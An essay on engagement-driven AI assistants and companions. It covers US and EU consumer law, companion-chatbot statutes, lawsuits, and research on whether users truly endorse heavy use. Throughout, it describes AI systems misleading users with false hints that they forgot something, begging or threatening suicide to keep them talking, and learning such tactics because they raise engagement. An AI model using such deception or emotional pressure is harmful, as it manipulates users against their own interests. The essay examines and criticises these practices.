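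EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that a high bar leaves vulnerable users suffering harm while every case turns into years of litigation over whether that harm was "significant" enough. Its example is TikTok. The Commission has opened four investigations into the platform since 2024, and the only one to reach a final decision concerned a scheme that paid users for screen time, which TikTok quickly withdrew. The features behind the first investigation are still there. On the other hand, a ban with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover probably ought to be hard to trigger. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover practices that fall short of the ban's threshold, because Article 10 requires distortion but not significant harm.

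### Could she have avoided it?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices. Under the statute, it can call a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, the first condition, substantial injury, usually means lost money or damage to health, and emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough. But a small harm to a great many people can be substantial, so a late night like Mara's, trivial on its own, might count if it happened to a million users. Tom has an easier claim because he has paid for months that he tried to cancel.

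The second condition concerns user choice. The FTC asks what people can reasonably do to avoid an injury. Companies will argue that an app is easy to avoid, since anyone can close it. The policy statement addresses part of this argument. It says that people can in some senses avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product they buy, but that this may be too expensive to be practicable. The FTC generally trusts people to look after themselves in a market, and steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to their free decisions.

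In FTC v. Neovi (2010), the Ninth Circuit asked whether consumers had "a free and informed choice". The case concerned a website that fraudsters used to write cheques on strangers' accounts, so the victims had made no choice. The question is harder for AI assistants, because their users did choose to use them, at least at the start.

Mara is free to ignore the hint, but she isn't informed, because she doesn't know that it is empty. She can't reasonably avoid an injury she has no reason to expect. By her fiftieth evening she may have worked it out, which would strengthen the company's argument. Tom, who is attached to his companion, has the opposite problem. He knows exactly what its plea is for, but ignoring it hurts. Whether he can reasonably avoid the injury depends on how much ignoring the plea hurts and on whether the company made it hurt. If the product itself discourages leaving, it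 would be strange to let the company argue that users could have left. But every good product is unpleasant to give up, and people who like their assistant can still reasonably avoid it.

Under the third condition in its statement, the FTC weighs the injury against the benefits that the practice itself produces. The comparison is therefore between an assistant with empty hints and the same assistant without them, so a company can't defend the hints by pointing out how helpful the to-do list is.

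The FTC might not need any of this in Mara's case. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Telling Mara "You've forgotten something about Thursday" does that if she hasn't forgotten anything, and the FTC doesn't have to prove substantial injury separately or ask whether she could have avoided it.

The Federal Trade Commission has used its powers against designs that trick people into paying. It obtained $245 million from Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, over buttons that led players to make purchases they hadn't intended. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test the way their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The agency was gathering information and didn't accuse any of the companies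 of breaking the law.

### Reminders every three hours

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It defines a companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, although the opening notice needn't appear more than once a day. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

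California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a published procedure for users at risk of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is an AI. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

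Neither law covers much of what keeps people talking. A three-hour reminder would not appear during Mara's twenty exchanges, and Tom already knows that his companion is an AI. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Both laws mainly cover disclosure and emergencies, though their reminders may still help a child who has lost track of time or forgotten that she is talking to an AI.

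### What the lawsuits have shown so far

The best-known American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its companions to make children dependent on them and that this contributed to his death. She also sued Google and the company's founders.

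In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. So Conway didn't decide whether the app made Setzer dependent or caused his death. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms weren't public, and the settlement doesn't show who would have won at trial.

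States have also sued. Kentucky was the first to sue a companion app company, alleging in January 2026 that Character Technologies preyed on children and led users to reveal their most private thoughts. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and more state suits have followed. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Character Technologies and other AI companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They also wanted the companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. The letter and complaints describe what officials believe and hope to prove.

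Two juries found social media companies liable in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mostly about children's safety and what Meta had told the public about it, so it is a less direct precedent for claims about prolonged use.

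The Los Angeles verdict matters because the plaintiff had used the products constantly for years, and the jury evidently didn't take this as proof that nothing was wrong. If anything, her heavy use was part of her case. But she started as a child, and the verdict concerns one person's history, so it doesn't establish that these products are addictive for people in general, let alone that AI assistants are.

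### Defences that rely on the user's choice

AI companies most directly treat use as consent in their terms of service. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and had been designed to foster dependence. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that any harm came at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms, under which users under 18 need a parent's permission, users may not bypass its safety measures, and people use the service at their own risk.

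This defence is weaker against children than against adults, because American law generally lets minors back out of contracts. Even with adults, courts often refuse to enforce a waiver that goes against public policy. A state that sues under its own consumer protection law also isn't bound by an arbitration clause that its residents accepted.

Assumption of risk is an older version of the same idea. A person who knowingly takes on a danger can't always sue when it hurts her. In California's leading case, Knight v. Jewett (1992), a woman sued over a finger injury from a friendly game of touch football. The state's supreme court held that players have no duty to one another to remove a sport's inherent risks, but mustn't increase them.

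That distinction suits assistants well, though courts developed it for sport and may not extend it to software. Ines accepted the risk of becoming attached, which comes with any good companion, but a companion can do its job without threatening suicide. For Mara, a bad plan is an inherent risk of using a planner, but empty hints are not, because a planner can work without them.

Comparative fault is usually a more promising defence, because it lets a jury blame both sides without finding that the user consented. Suppose a jury values a user's losses at $100,000 and finds him 60% responsible because he ignored repeated suggestions to take a break. In California he would still get $40,000. In Florida he would get nothing, because a person who is more than half to blame generally can't recover in a negligence case.

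Dividing fault between the user and the company seems a more honest way to account for user choice than treating continued use as consent. A jury can accept both that Tom should have deleted the app and that the company shouldn't have had his companion beg him to stay. But the company may have caused his failure to leave. If the jury counts that failure fully against him, the companies that manipulate users most effectively will get the largest reductions in damages.

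The free speech defence appeals to a user's choice, though it doesn't depend on her consent. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its characters say. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output is speech. She let the product liability claims proceed only so far as they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled before a trial could test either point.

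Courts in the social media cases have drawn a similar line between a platform's design and the posts on it. Endless scrolling is easy to separate from the videos people scroll through. But the assistant feature that keeps Mara talking is a sentence, so a judge who orders the company to remove it is restricting what its product may say. A general ban on clingy language is therefore vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A rule against false hints is safer because American law has long let governments punish companies for misleading their customers.

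## Better evidence of agreement than use

Even with a rule against false hints, Mara's provider wouldn't know whether she wants the long evenings. Her use can't settle that, but knowing whether she endorses it on reflection would help. Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this kind of approval in 1971.

Frankfurt imagined three addicts who all want to take the same drug. The unwilling addict, whom Tom resembles, feels defeated by a force other than his own when he gives in. The willing addict is glad to have the desire. According to the online summary *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he began to lose it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

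A dealer couldn't tell from his sales which of the three kinds of addict a customer was. Ines may be a willing addict, and we could find out by asking what she would do if her attachment began to fade. If she would try to revive it, she endorses it. Many users are probably closer to the wanton, at least about this habit, because they have never thought about it. Asking them for their view may create one they didn't have.

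### Approval that the product produced

The main objection is that a company can manufacture endorsement too. The later Mara, who came to like the hints after a year of them, may also approve of liking them. If she does, she passes Frankfurt's test, because it depends only on how her desires fit together now.

The philosopher John Christman replies that it also matters how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes his conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. She must not have resisted its development while paying attention to it, or must be someone who wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

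To apply this test to Mara, someone would have to tell her how she came to like the hints. Suppose the model learned to give them because they kept people talking, some of them were empty, and she got used to them. Her liking passes if she doesn't mind learning this, but fails if she says she would have switched the hints off had she known, even if she still enjoys them. The test also gives a sensible result for the girl who learned to love Bach, since she probably wouldn't mind hearing how her piano teacher got her to love it.

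But Mara judges this history with the values it gave her. Christman's second condition excludes influences that stop her from reflecting, such as exhaustion. It doesn't obviously exclude an influence that changes what she cares about and then lets her reflect clearly. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also considers the worry that this view of autonomy seems to demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Mara can't review a process she never noticed, so she depends on the provider to describe it.

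Christman later made the test easier to pass. A person no longer has to identify with the desire, as long as she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history. Quante (2013) criticises this change in *Autonomous by Default*. The easier test still seems fairer for judging leisure, because few people identify with an hour of idle chat but most wouldn't feel alienated from it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply similar ideas to software. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, and combining the two gives four cases:

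| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes that about herself** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes that about herself** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Engagement can at best help a company distinguish between the columns. It doesn't show whether a pleasure is guilty or righteous, because a user may spend equally long on either kind.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences should ask for her consent first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone whose viewing history suggests a love of 1970s musicals can say whether that is right. Mara's assistant could ask whether she likes carrying on after her list is finished.

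They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a system could try to change meta-preferences too. So the assistant could influence any answer Mara gives, though some kinds of evidence are harder to manufacture than others.

### Asking her away from the product

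The simplest measure is to ask Mara when she isn't using the assistant. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did something similar with 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

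Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it picked less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so more use didn't mean that people wanted the political tweets it showed them. A defender of engagement can fairly point out that use and preference didn't conflict for tweets as a whole.

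Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents as Twitter's did. So people's considered answers may have produced a timeline that was more comfortable to read without being wiser choices. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter could have found better ones.

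For Mara, the equivalent would be to show her, over breakfast, several endings to last week's conversations, some with hints and some without, and ask which kind she wants. Her answer would show what she prefers when nothing is tempting her to reply. But she might misjudge how a hint feels at ten past nine, or give the answer that sounds more disciplined. And if a year of hints has changed her tastes, she may still have them at breakfast.

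### Could she train it herself?

A defender might say nobody needs to ask Mara, because if she dislikes the long evenings, she can ignore the hints until the assistant learns to stop. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead a user would have to plan to do this.

As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to engage, while system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm wants long engagement and learns from whether users engage at all. Suppose it can offer Mara a plain assistant, worth r_b to her each evening, or a clingy one that keeps her longer but is worth only r_a. If enough other users are happy with the clingy version, the algorithm will offer it to her too unless she refuses to use it. Refusing is worthwhile only if her planning horizon, roughly the number of evenings she takes into account,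 is longer than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

If the plain assistant is worth 5 an evening to her and the clingy one 4, the horizon is 5 / (5 − 4) = 5 evenings. She gives up 4 by refusing the clingy one tonight and gains 1 on each later evening, so she has to care about the next four evenings as well as this one. If the clingy version is worth 4.8, she has to look 25 evenings ahead. The smaller the nuisance, the further ahead she has to look, because she still gives up the whole assistant tonight but gains less on each later evening.

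A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the clingy version every evening. The algorithm can't distinguish her from someone who likes that version, so her failure to train the algorithm isn't evidence that she is content.

Shirali shows that a small, costly signal can help, such as a button that takes a little effort to press and does nothing except record that the user isn't interested. Mara can then object without giving up the assistant every time. If pressing the button costs her c, the horizon she needs becomes

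(r_b − (ρr_a − c)) / (r_b − r_a)

where ρ is the length of a plain session divided by the length of a clingy one. With values of 5 and 4, a cost of 0.5, and sessions of ten and twenty exchanges, ρ is 0.5 and the horizon falls from 5 evenings to 3.5. But if the plain session takes four exchanges, as Mara's does, ρ is 0.2 and the horizon falls only to 4.7. In this model, the button helps least when the clingy version prolongs the session most.

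If Mara presses such a button, that is good evidence that she minds the hints, because she gets nothing else for her effort. But she may mind them and still not press it, because she doesn't think far enough ahead. The model also assumes that users know what each version is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies, which overstates what either is likely to know.

### Limits she sets herself

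If Mara sets a limit on her evening use, she probably doesn't endorse going past it. Take-up of such limits varies a lot. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 89% of people offered daily time limits used them. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) found that only about 25% of players used voluntary limits in an online game. The rest may have been happy with how much they played, or may not have expected the limits to help.

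People can also set limits they don't need. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts committing them to go to the gym. Many accepted and exercised more, but their decisions partly reflected mistaken beliefs and inconsistent judgements of what the contracts were worth. In *Too much commitment?*, Ek and Samahita (2023) let people pay to have tempting YouTube videos removed while they did a tedious task. A significant share overestimated how much they needed this. Mara may likewise be too pessimistic about her evenings when she sets a limit at breakfast.

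A limit also has to be hard enough to ignore. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on self-imposed limits for watching videos, calls finding the right strictness a universal challenge for such tools and notes that people can easily dismiss iPhone time limits.

Assistants have begun to offer very mild versions. Since July 2026, Claude users have been able to set quiet hours and break reminders, which Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes as "reminders of your own preferences". Users can always continue past them, according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. The press report *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* says that safety researchers had the idea months earlier, but that some colleagues thought the study behind it was too small and not rigorous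 enough.

There is little evidence yet on whether such reminders change how people use assistants. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week field study in which 45 frequent chatbot users were given a browser tool that flagged flattery, overconfidence and other problems in replies. Nearly all said they became more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily change their behaviour noticeably. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six obstacles on 24 people, such as having to hold down four keys to read a reply. These made people work harder and feel more ownership of what they wrote. The researchers dropped long lockouts before the study because the lockouts might feel like a punishment. Neither study tested reminders to stop, so they are only a rough guide.

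If Mara sets quiet hours from nine and dismisses the reminder every night, she may be giving in to temptation or she may have changed her mind. Offering her a lock that she can't dismiss until morning would help show which. If she accepts, she presumably doesn't trust her later choices. If she declines, she may want to keep the freedom to stay up, though people also decline locks because they overestimate their willpower.

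### Two weeks without it

Someone who stops using an assistant for a while and then freely returns has had a chance to compare life with and without it. In mid-2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Most participants, like Mara, mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

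The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They also met more people in person, and some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Their working time didn't measurably change, and their emotional state and general well-being didn't measurably improve. Two weeks after the break, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

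By then they were free to use AI as they liked. The two-week group reported considerably less use than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records covered fewer people and only one assistant, so both results could be right. People may also have overestimated how much they had cut down.

Many people went back to ChatGPT after trying life without it, which counts in its favour. But the study gives an incomplete picture of who would return. Everyone in it was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users may not have taken part. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, which the researchers tried to correct for statistically.

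People don't always return to a chatbot once they are free to stop. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day. After the study ended, only 22% of the chatbot group carried on, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is good evidence against the idea that companions hook everyone who tries them, but it is weaker evidence about people like Ines, who sought one out.

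If Mara took two weeks off, then resumed planning with the assistant but stopped after her list, the late chats were probably just a habit. If she went back to twenty exchanges, she might have missed the chats, or the hints might still work on her as well as before. To find out which, she would need to return to a version without hints.

### With and without the hook

An A/B test can measure how much use a feature causes. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based assistant. For 18 days, about half got a warm, engaging persona and the rest got a concise, neutral one. Both personas used the same underlying model.

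People with the warm persona exchanged 24.2% more messages with the assistant than people with the neutral one, so roughly one in five of their exchanges wouldn't have happened with the neutral persona. They also created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports, so some of the extra conversation produced something.

The results depended on why people had come. Among those whose opening message asked for information, the warm persona increased exchanges in the first session by 15.9% and files by 18.7%. Among those who came to socialise, exchanges rose by a similar 16%, but files didn't significantly increase. These users also came back for 49.4% more sessions, and they did produce more in those later sessions.

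Files are a reasonable measure for Mara, who comes for a plan. If a version without hints gave her equally good plans in four exchanges instead of twenty, the extra sixteen did not improve them. She might still enjoy those exchanges, though, so the comparison shows the effect of the hints but not whether she wants it. Files are the wrong measure for Ines, who comes for the conversation itself.

She could settle that better by using each version for a month and then choosing one at breakfast. The order matters because a month of hints might change what she likes. If she started with the plain version, she would at least know it before the hints began. A provider could run this test cheaply.

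### Asking again later

Mara may want something different next year, so the provider should ask her again from time to time. When ChatGPT suggests a break, as OpenAI describes, a user who presses "Keep chatting" renews her agreement in a small way. But the question comes mid-session and is only about whether she wants to continue now.

The company could more usefully ask her about the hints themselves at a calm moment, and switch them off if she doesn't answer. A yes would be real permission until the company asks again, provided it doesn't ask so often that she clicks yes out of fatigue.

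Where people think about the answer also matters. Claude's new recap of a person's use includes questions, such as what she wants to keep doing herself, and an offer to discuss them with Claude. This may help many people notice a habit they dislike. But someone worried about relying too much on an assistant would do better to discuss that worry with a friend, who has no part in the habit.

Even a well-designed request to renew consent can't rule out that the product has shaped the user's answer. If Tom says yes because he can't imagine evenings without his AI companion, asking him again next year may only show that he is still attached to it. A break from the companion before he is asked would help, but he might refuse to take one.

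### Why should breakfast decide?

Most of these measures treat what Mara decides when she is calm and well rested as final, and it isn't obvious why they should. Adults are entitled to choose comfort, attachment and wasted evenings. A widower who talks to an AI companion until one in the morning may know that it doesn't love him and that he will be tired the next day, and the choice is still his to make.

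Mara's interests at breakfast also affect the limits she sets. It is easy to be strict then, because she is enjoying a rested morning and doesn't yet have to sit through the evening. A critic who treats those limits as what she really wants, and her chatting at ten as an impulse, assumes what they have to prove.

A person's considered judgment about their own desires can also be mistaken. A man raised to be ashamed of loving other men may sincerely wish, whenever he thinks about it, that he didn't. His disapproval is the mistake, and an app that acted on it would harm him. Desires about one's own desires can come from prejudice or vanity, like any other desire.

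People also accept a good deal of influence on their leisure without this kind of test. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and nobody asks readers the next morning whether they were glad they stayed up. Critics may be holding companion apps to a higher standard because they don't enjoy using them.

This objection defeats any proposal to limit Mara's evening chats, say to twenty minutes, on the grounds that she would disapprove of them the next morning. It is a much weaker objection to limits on the provider. A rule that the assistant may not pretend she has forgotten something restricts the company, and she can still chat until three. We can defend that rule without deciding whether her evening or her morning judgment should count, because she didn't agree at either time to be misled. The pretence does mislead her, whereas a reader who turns the page after a cliffhanger does find another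 chapter.

The same applies to what a company may infer. Mara loses nothing if the company stops citing her late replies as permission. If it also lets her switch off the hints, she can still leave them on if she likes them.

But the distinction doesn't settle every case. If Ines wants a companion that begs her to stay, a ban on begging takes away something she would choose. The company could let her switch the begging on, but then someone has to decide whether her choice is good enough, which brings back the difficulties of measuring endorsement.

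Tom's case is harder still. Suppose he asks the company on Sunday morning not to let him renew that night, but by then he wants to. The company has to override either his earlier request or his present wish. It could make any renewal wait until Monday morning, which seems a decent compromise, but that still favours what Tom wants when he is calmer.

An assistant can also keep people talking without tricking them. The warm persona on Agnes AI made people talk more, and requiring a colder one would spoil the product for those who like warmth. Even an assistant that made no false hints or pleas could be better company than some of its users have at home. Some of them might spend more time with it than they think they should, though the company had done nothing wrong. The company could offer them limits and ask now and then whether they were content. A critic who wanted to go further would have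 to justify restricting the users themselves.
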